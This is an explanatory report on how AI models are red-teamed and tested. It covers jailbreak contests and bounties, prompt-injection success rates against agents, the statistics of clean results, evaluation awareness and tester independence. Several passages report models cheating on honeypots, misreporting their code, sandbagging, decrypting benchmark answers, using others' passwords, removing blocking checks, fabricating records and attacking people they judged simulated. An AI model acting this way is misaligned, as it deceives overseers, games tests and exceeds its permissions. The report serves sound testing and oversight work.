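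Attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times, getting a model to break a rule in an average of 12.7% of their sessions. Claude models were the most resistant. But every one of the 22 models failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour the organisers targeted, which a customer could not have learned from the average alone.

A fixed test made up of direct requests would have missed most of the problem. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they addressed the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

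The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks worked 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models. Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on the others too.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' robustness in this competition with their scores on a science benchmark, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

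Models have improved since then, at least against known attacks. On OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in search results and other tool output, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. On a similar test using connections to outside services, the score rose from 65% to 100%. Once a model scores 100%, a fixed test can't measure further improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to keep inventing new attacks.

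### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's bounty covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them actively participated. Anthropic says they spent more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

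Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unrestricted model. By the stricter standard, nobody got more than six. But the prototype filters refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic did not consider them practical to release. It is much easier to build a filter that blocks attacks if it is allowed to block many legitimate questions too.

The public challenge in February 2025 used a newer design meant to avoid this problem. In Anthropic's own measurements, it increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

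If the contest had ended on day five, it would have reported no failures. The results don't show whether the new filters were weaker than the prototype, because too much else had changed, including the subject, the number of questions and the people. Anthropic also didn't announce the prizes until the third day.

Two features made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, although Anthropic calculated that running it again would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all submissions.

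*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor to these filters. The red-teamers who tested it included participants in a HackerOne programme, UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI. By June 2026 the company was using the same approach against hacking, and the crowd in its Gray Swan contest found no universal jailbreak. Specialists have done better than crowds. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

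### How long do experts need?

UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so it distinguishes between systems by measuring how much expert time a jailbreak takes. Its *Trends Report* compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

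That progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can undo its training to refuse and switch off its filters, and the developer can't repair it afterwards.

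The 2026 results mostly concern hacking:

| System | Type of misuse | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including for multi-step tasks |
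| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round | Universal jailbreaks, including for long tasks |

If 10 minutes was typical for topics other than biology in 2025, 6 hours for hacking is an improvement, and it suggests that developers have extended their strongest protections to a second subject. But the figures come from different systems, and UK AISI's access and skills have also changed. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its own staff. It also warns that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

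Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using a program to send one system thousands of prompts until one worked. If programs do more of the searching, an hour of expert time may involve many more attacks in 2026 than it did in 2024.

### What each kind of red team covers

| Approach | Who attacks | What it covers best | Effort and cost in these cases |
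|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Government staff or specialist firms, often with inside access | A few severe risks, in depth | Minutes to months; fees rarely public |
| Public competition | Anyone who signs up | Many models and scenarios | Almost 2,000 people and $171,800 in prizes |
| Bounty | Researchers who earn money for results | One well-defined target | 183 active people, over 3,000 hours, up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak |
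| Automated red-teaming | Programs, often AI models themselves | Very large numbers of variations, and quick retests | More than 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6 |

Crowdsourced red-teaming is cheap. The prizes in the agent competition work out at about 10 cents per attempt, and those in Anthropic's public challenge at about $15 per hour of work, though neither figure includes the organisers' staff or computing. Automated search can be expensive. OpenAI did not publish a price for its 700,000 GPU hours, but at an assumed rental rate of $1.50 per hour they would cost about $1 million.

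Crowdworkers also tend to favour attacks that succeed easily. Feffer and colleagues found that in early exercises they had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it reliably produced harmful output. Harder problems could go untested. Experts had more freedom, and in two of the exercises they worked for six or seven months before release, but whoever picks the experts also decides which risks get attention. Programs miss things too, because they depend on a grader to recognise a successful attack, and a grader trained to detect insults won't detect a leaked password.

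Permission matters too. A bounty gives outsiders a clear right to attack the system, which they might not otherwise have.

It makes sense to use the methods together, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Four private teams had access to the model for more than a month from 3 June, and before the launch OpenAI fixed everything they found. UK AISI's testing was then a useful check on that work, because UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

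### What a working attack proves

A confirmed jailbreak is stronger than most evidence about AI safety, because others can repeat the attack and see for themselves.

A successful attack by a red team doesn't show how common the failure is. The 12.7% from the agent competition is the success rate of people who were trying to break the rules, in scenarios the organisers had chosen. It doesn't mean that an agent will misbehave in one of every eight ordinary conversations. How often customers run into trouble depends on how many people attack the product and how good they are at it, which a red team doesn't measure.

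It is also uncertain whether real criminals would find the same jailbreak. They can't see the filters as the testers can, and the company may ban their accounts while they search. But they have no deadline, and once one succeeds, the rest can copy the method. The 10-minute result in the *Trends Report* came from this kind of public knowledge.

It is hardest to judge whether a repair covers related failures. OpenAI's retest took one jailbreak from 10% to 0%, which shows that the repair stopped that jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. The agent competition supports this expectation, because models from the same company shared weaknesses and some attacks needed only small changes to work on many behaviours. A single finding is therefore often one of many related failures.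 A better retest would have new attackers try to get around the repair, starting from the original attack.

Broader repairs also block more legitimate work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can hinder harmless users.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2024 that red-teaming had become a way to reassure regulators. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned it eight times but did not specify which risks a team should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. After examining 104 research papers and six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat, the researchers concluded that it "verges on security theater" to present red-teaming as an answer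 to every risk.

The evidence was mostly that the six red-teaming exercises were vague. Many teams had a goal as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour, and only three exercises led to the publication of specific examples. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, and none gave a complete cost. Readers often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. All six exercises found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

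A related weakness was that most of the papers covered only one kind of harm. Of the 104, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaking private data.

The researchers studied a small sample of six red-teaming exercises and could use only what companies had made public. In every case, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers criticised how organisations described and used red-teaming, but wanted it to continue alongside other checks.

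They proposed that a report should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its preset goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model had been through. Recent reports include much of this. Anthropic published its rules, hours, prizes and grading errors, and disclosed that testers had beaten its safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 gives the computing time, how long the private teams had access, and a success rate before and after repair. It also says that UK AISI kept getting past the safeguards, which a company that only wanted to look safe would probably have left out.

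Some of the criticism still holds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and a well-documented budget doesn't fix that. For example, a team could spend months attacking a filter without checking whether anyone responds to its alerts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also lists building trust as one aim of outside testing, and a company can gain trust from having hired testers, whatever they find.

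OpenAI also put GPT-5.6 on sale even though UK AISI had broken its safeguards in every round and expected to do so again. OpenAI argues that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, so the aim is to make finding them take a lot of time and effort. This is reasonable, but it makes the attackers' effort the most important number to publish, and OpenAI says only that UK AISI's jailbreaks often took hours.

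## How much should a clean result reassure anyone?

Participants in Anthropic's private contest against Fable 5 made 2,000 submissions, and every one failed. Developers hope for results like this before a release. But a clean result is harder to interpret than a working jailbreak, because a dangerous model can also pass a test that is too small or checks for the wrong things.

### The rule of three

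Suppose that a model fails with the same unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest failure rate that still fits the record is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

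Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a product that people use 10 million times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million uses |
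|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But for someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, 10,000 clean trials leave only about a half chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. In general, after n clean trials, the chance that the next n are clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). At 10 million uses a day, 10,000 uses take less than a minute and a half.

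Whether it matters that a test can miss rare failures depends on the harm. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 replies would contain harassment. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 replies would have a 42% chance of containing none. A company can probably tolerate missing a few rude replies, but not a few sets of working instructions for a biological weapon.

Tests of agents usually have far fewer trials, because each run is long and expensive. In the UK AISI hacking tests that reached real systems, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that was the model's true rate in those conditions, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

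### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI companies. A common target for the worst failures of an aircraft system is less than one per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines running at once about 340 years.

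In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli argued that quantifying the reliability of such software would take an excessive amount of testing. They found that models of "reliability growth", which engineers use to predict future failures from how failures become rarer as they fix a program, did not avoid this problem. Littlewood similarly concluded, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

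AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, which is that they can test a chatbot on millions of short questions that take seconds each. This doesn't help much with tasks that take an agent hours. A clean record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Aircraft makers can supplement their tests with evidence about how people designed and checked each part of the software. AI developers have much less evidence of this kind, because nobody wrote the model's weights line by line.

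### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three gives too low an upper bound on the failure rate if the trials resemble one another. Suppose a tester's 10,000 prompts are 100 ideas, each worded in 100 ways, and the filter treats every version of an idea alike. The tester has then run only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Automated attack programs are especially likely to inflate the count this way because they produce variations very easily.

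The rule also assumes that test conditions match real use. Customers connect models to tools the tester never tried and have longer conversations than the tester did. Anthropic's tests before release did not show how severely its models would misbehave in hacking tests with a live internet connection, and more trials of the same kind would probably not have helped. Testing on samples of past conversations, as OpenAI does, brings the conditions closer to real use, but people ask for new things when a model becomes more capable.

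The bound applies to trials drawn at random, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for an approach that works and then uses it repeatedly. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, no one fully succeeded in the first five days, but someone did before the week ended.

Two thousand failed attacks by skilled testers are more reassuring than 2,000 harmless questions that cause no failure, because skilled people trying to cause a failure should find one sooner than random users would. There is no formula for how much more reassuring they are, because that depends on the testers' skill and on whether they tried the right kind of attack.

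### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test that records only whether a model failed loses information about near misses. Two questions may both get a refusal, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

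The researchers first measure, for each test question, the probability that the model would give the harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one question in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten most dangerous questions in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

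Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have reported a clean result.

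Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using an AI model to write 100,000 questions about each. Their forecasts of the risk from 90,000 questions, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Their forecasts of the worst question's risk were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single question was particularly dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

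A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, but it is much better than no estimate. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is fast to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer with the key information, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would elicit that information in more than half of attempts.

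The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while popular products handle billions of requests. They also assumed that real users would ask the same mix of questions as the testers and that attackers would not adapt. The method therefore helps with the small size of tests, but not with changed conditions or determined attackers. Outside testers would also have to repeat each question many times unless they could see the model's probabilities, which many developers don't allow. Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method after release to warn a developer when real requests are getting close to producing a failure.

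### Combining two clean results

Testing in more than one way can help, and an invented example shows by how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If it does, an outside test would catch the flaw 60% of the time and a red team would catch it 70% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm. If m is the chance that every check misses a real flaw, the chance that the model is flawed after all of them come back clean is

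0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

The numerator is the chance that the model has the flaw and every check misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the 80% chance that the model doesn't have the flaw.

| Clean results | Chance of missing a real flaw (m) | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100% | 20% |
| Outside test only | 40% | 9.1% |
| Red team only | 30% | 7.0% |
| Both, with independent misses | 12% | 2.9% |
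| Both, with blind spots that overlap as far as possible | 30% | 7.0% |
| Red team and a weaker check (catches 50%) with independent misses | 15% | 3.6% |

If the misses are independent, the chance that both checks miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, and the remaining risk falls to about 2.9%. If the blind spots overlap as far as possible, the outside test misses everything the red team misses, and the risk is about 7%, the same as without the outside test. Ten more teams with the same blind spots would leave it at 7%. Using different methods matters more than adding testers, because a single check that catches half of all flaws, independently of the red team, would lower the risk to 3.6%.

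Nobody knows the real catch rates of these checks or how much the checks overlap. Butler and Finelli faced a similar difficulty with safety systems that run several separately written programs in the hope that they won't all fail together. They argued that when failures are extremely rare, experiments can't justify assuming that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run about once in a trillion, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

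AI testers are likely to share blind spots because they often start from the same threat models, use the same early version of the model and rely on AI graders with similar weaknesses. But the overlap isn't complete, since UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after private teams had tested it and repairs had followed. That may be because the institute used different methods, or had more skill or better access.

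### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every test it recognises will miss the same flaw, even if the tests use different methods.

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning and count the runs in which it mentions a test. This misses recognition that the model never writes down, so researchers also examine its internal activity. They also check whether awareness affects behaviour, by varying how test-like a situation appears or by comparing test results with real use.

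| Source of the measurement | Model and setting | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5.2, in a test before release | The model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% of runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, in an automated audit | Internal signs of awareness that shaped a real choice | 43% of transcripts |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, same measure | Same | 36%, 35% and 32% |
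| OpenAI | Six models, in a safety test | The written reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0% to 83.7% of cases |
| OpenAI | The same six models, in comparable real use | Same | 4.6% to 23.5% of cases |

UK AISI's figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Anthropic's figures come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). For those figures, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more counted, which required a link between the model's awareness and something it chose to do.

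The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can wonder whether it is being tested in almost every run but act on that suspicion in fewer than half. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

These figures don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little or no estimate of either. The complaint is fair, because without an estimate a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

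### Better behaviour in tests, or worse?

A model may behave better when it notices a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some evidence of this from a honeypot, a task that makes cheating easy and tempting. Adding one sentence telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

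Fable 5.2 also did best on the larger benchmark that included this task, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated when peralice tried it on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in the scoring. In some of the honeypots it had also misreported what its code did, so it looked honest until someone compared its claims with the code. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it is a good example of how a low score can partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a certain kind of trap.

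OpenAI found the opposite effect. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The explanation seems to be how each model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they treated the genuine warnings as attacks. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

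Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes another way that awareness of being tested can make behaviour worse. Gemini sometimes concluded that a contrived situation was a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or a simulation without consequences, and took more undesired actions as a result.

When a model recognises a test, the result can also misstate its ability. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reported cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers, which would make it look more capable than it was. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the company's view that a model might do this on someone's instructions or by its own choice,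 for example to improve its chances of release. A model could then get a clean result on a dangerous-capability test despite having the ability the test was meant to find.

### Why a bad result keeps more of its value

Evaluation awareness weakens a clean result more than a bad one. In the example above, a clean outside test reduced the chance of a flaw from 20% to 9.1%. If awareness cuts the test's chance of catching the flaw from 60% to 20%, a clean result reduces the chance of a flaw only to 16.7%. But a flaw that the test does find is real whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

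UK AISI's investigation of its July incident provides strong evidence against the objection that a model may misbehave in a test only because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated people, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems.

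A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may do the same after release. This fits OpenAI's finding that its models mentioned a test in up to 23.5% of cases drawn from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Such a result shows that the flaw exists, but the model may fail more or less often in ordinary use, as in OpenAI's comparison.

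With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking evaluations.

An improvement is harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that, across more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The newest model also has the highest awareness score, which could make its result look better than it should.

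Awareness probably doesn't explain most of the fall, though. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the rate dropped from 21% to 3.3%, while Anthropic's awareness measure rose only from 35% to 36%. This comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic took the two measurements in different tests. In a similar case, UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their investigations of the July incident, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

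### What the remedies have achieved

The most common remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and paired them with realistic computer systems, and Business Standard reports that the company considers this helpful but insufficient. The gains don't last, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that fooled one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Models can recognize even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

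Researchers can also raise or lower a model's test awareness by changing its internal activity, then see whether its behaviour changes. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) was the first quantitative study of how test awareness affects safety. This method is a more direct check than counting a model's remarks about tests, and Anthropic used a similar one on Claude Mythos Preview. But outside testers can use it only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without such access, governments and outside testers may soon be unable to verify rigorous claims that a model won't escape human control.

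Anthropic also tries to make it harmless for a model to recognize a test. Its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, encourages Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If this worked perfectly, high awareness scores wouldn't matter. The drop from 34% to 7% in peralice's small experiment suggests it doesn't yet work in every situation.

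OpenAI's comparison of test results with real use gives some reason to trust such tests. The six models did worse in the test than in practice, but those that scored better in the test also tended to do better in practice. A test can therefore help a company choose the safer of two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations of real use and with AI agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, those agents found models that had used other people's passwords to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Of the three methods, observing real use has the blind spots that differ most clearly from those of the others, because there is usually no test for the model to recognise. But most of that evidence comes after release,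 unless the developer's own staff use the model first.

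## Can testers who depend on the company be trusted?

A test can also mislead because the tester has a reason to go easy on the developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies share their unreleased models voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this leads to short testing windows and limited access.

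Neither of them named a softened report. Testers have also published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers, such as METR's study of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. But a softened report looks just like an honest one, so nobody can tell from the critical reports how much testers left out of others.

Like evaluation awareness, dependence on the developer weakens a clean report more than a report of a flaw. In the earlier example, a clean outside test lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 9.1%. If the tester withholds a quarter of the flaws it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to 12.1%. A reported flaw may even be more believable, because the tester took a risk by publishing it.

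### What a developer can control

A tester's independence depends on who chooses it, pays it, gives it access to the model, decides what it may publish and can end the relationship. A tester can be independent of the company in some of these ways but not in others.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR could offend a developer without losing its funding, but it can't test an unreleased model without that developer's permission. Chan's remark was about access, so changing who pays testers would not remove the pressure he describes.

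Outside testers had little control over the conclusions of Google DeepMind's 2025 tests. They handed over their data and analyses, and the company's staff judged how serious the problems were and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Testers in this position may be honest but still have no say in what the public reads. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

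Anthropic has brought in Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess its models' behaviour from inside the company. Anthropic pays for this directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but a damning report could hurt Accenture's own sales.

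| Arrangement | Who chose the tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who writes the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR drafts and approves; Anthropic can edit |
| Faculty's work inside Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard |
| Google DeepMind's outside tests, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's staff |
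| UK AISI's tests before release | UK AISI and the developer, by agreement | The British government | The developer | UK AISI in its own reports, the developer in its system card |

In all four cases, the developer can end the arrangement by not sharing its next model.

Testers can also have personal ties to a company. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. Some critics suspect testers of the opposite bias, because several have close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. It would be hard to find enough testers with no ties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that specialist organisations probably had only a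 few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI.

### When sellers chose their raters

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI audits will repeat the mistakes of bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid an agency to grade each bond. A bank could ask several agencies what grade they would probably give and hire the most generous, so an agency with strict standards lost business.

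The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the credit rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Some of the high grades were honest mistakes, since the agencies' models treated a nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely. But an agency that discovered the error first would have had to lower its grades and lose clients.

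AI developers have less to gain from shopping around for a lenient tester, because so far few customers or regulators insist on a clean report. The temptation will grow if a clean report starts to bring legal protection or cheaper insurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms as one way to prevent such shopping.

The US Senate voted in 2010 for a more direct solution, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to bonds. The final law left the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and decide, and the commission never adopted the system.

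### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on such a system comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

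Under the new system, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest people.

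The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ), mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks and the bonus together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is very similar, and the trial shows that changing auditors' incentives can change both what they report and what companies do. But AI risk often has no agreed measure like the ones used for pollution, where two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about what the key risks of AI are or how they might arise.

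An AI tester can please a developer without reporting any false numbers. It can pick easy tasks, make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities, or word its conclusion gently. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol all came from the same data, and a back-check would have reproduced all three. It is also hard to pay testers for accuracy when nobody knows the true value.

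Some AI claims are easier to recheck, like a chimney reading. A second team can replay a jailbreak, repeat a benchmark or check whether the company followed its own release procedure. The Gujarat results probably apply best to these claims. For dangerous abilities, a back-check could reward a second team for finding something the tester missed, which would at least give the tester a reason to try hard.

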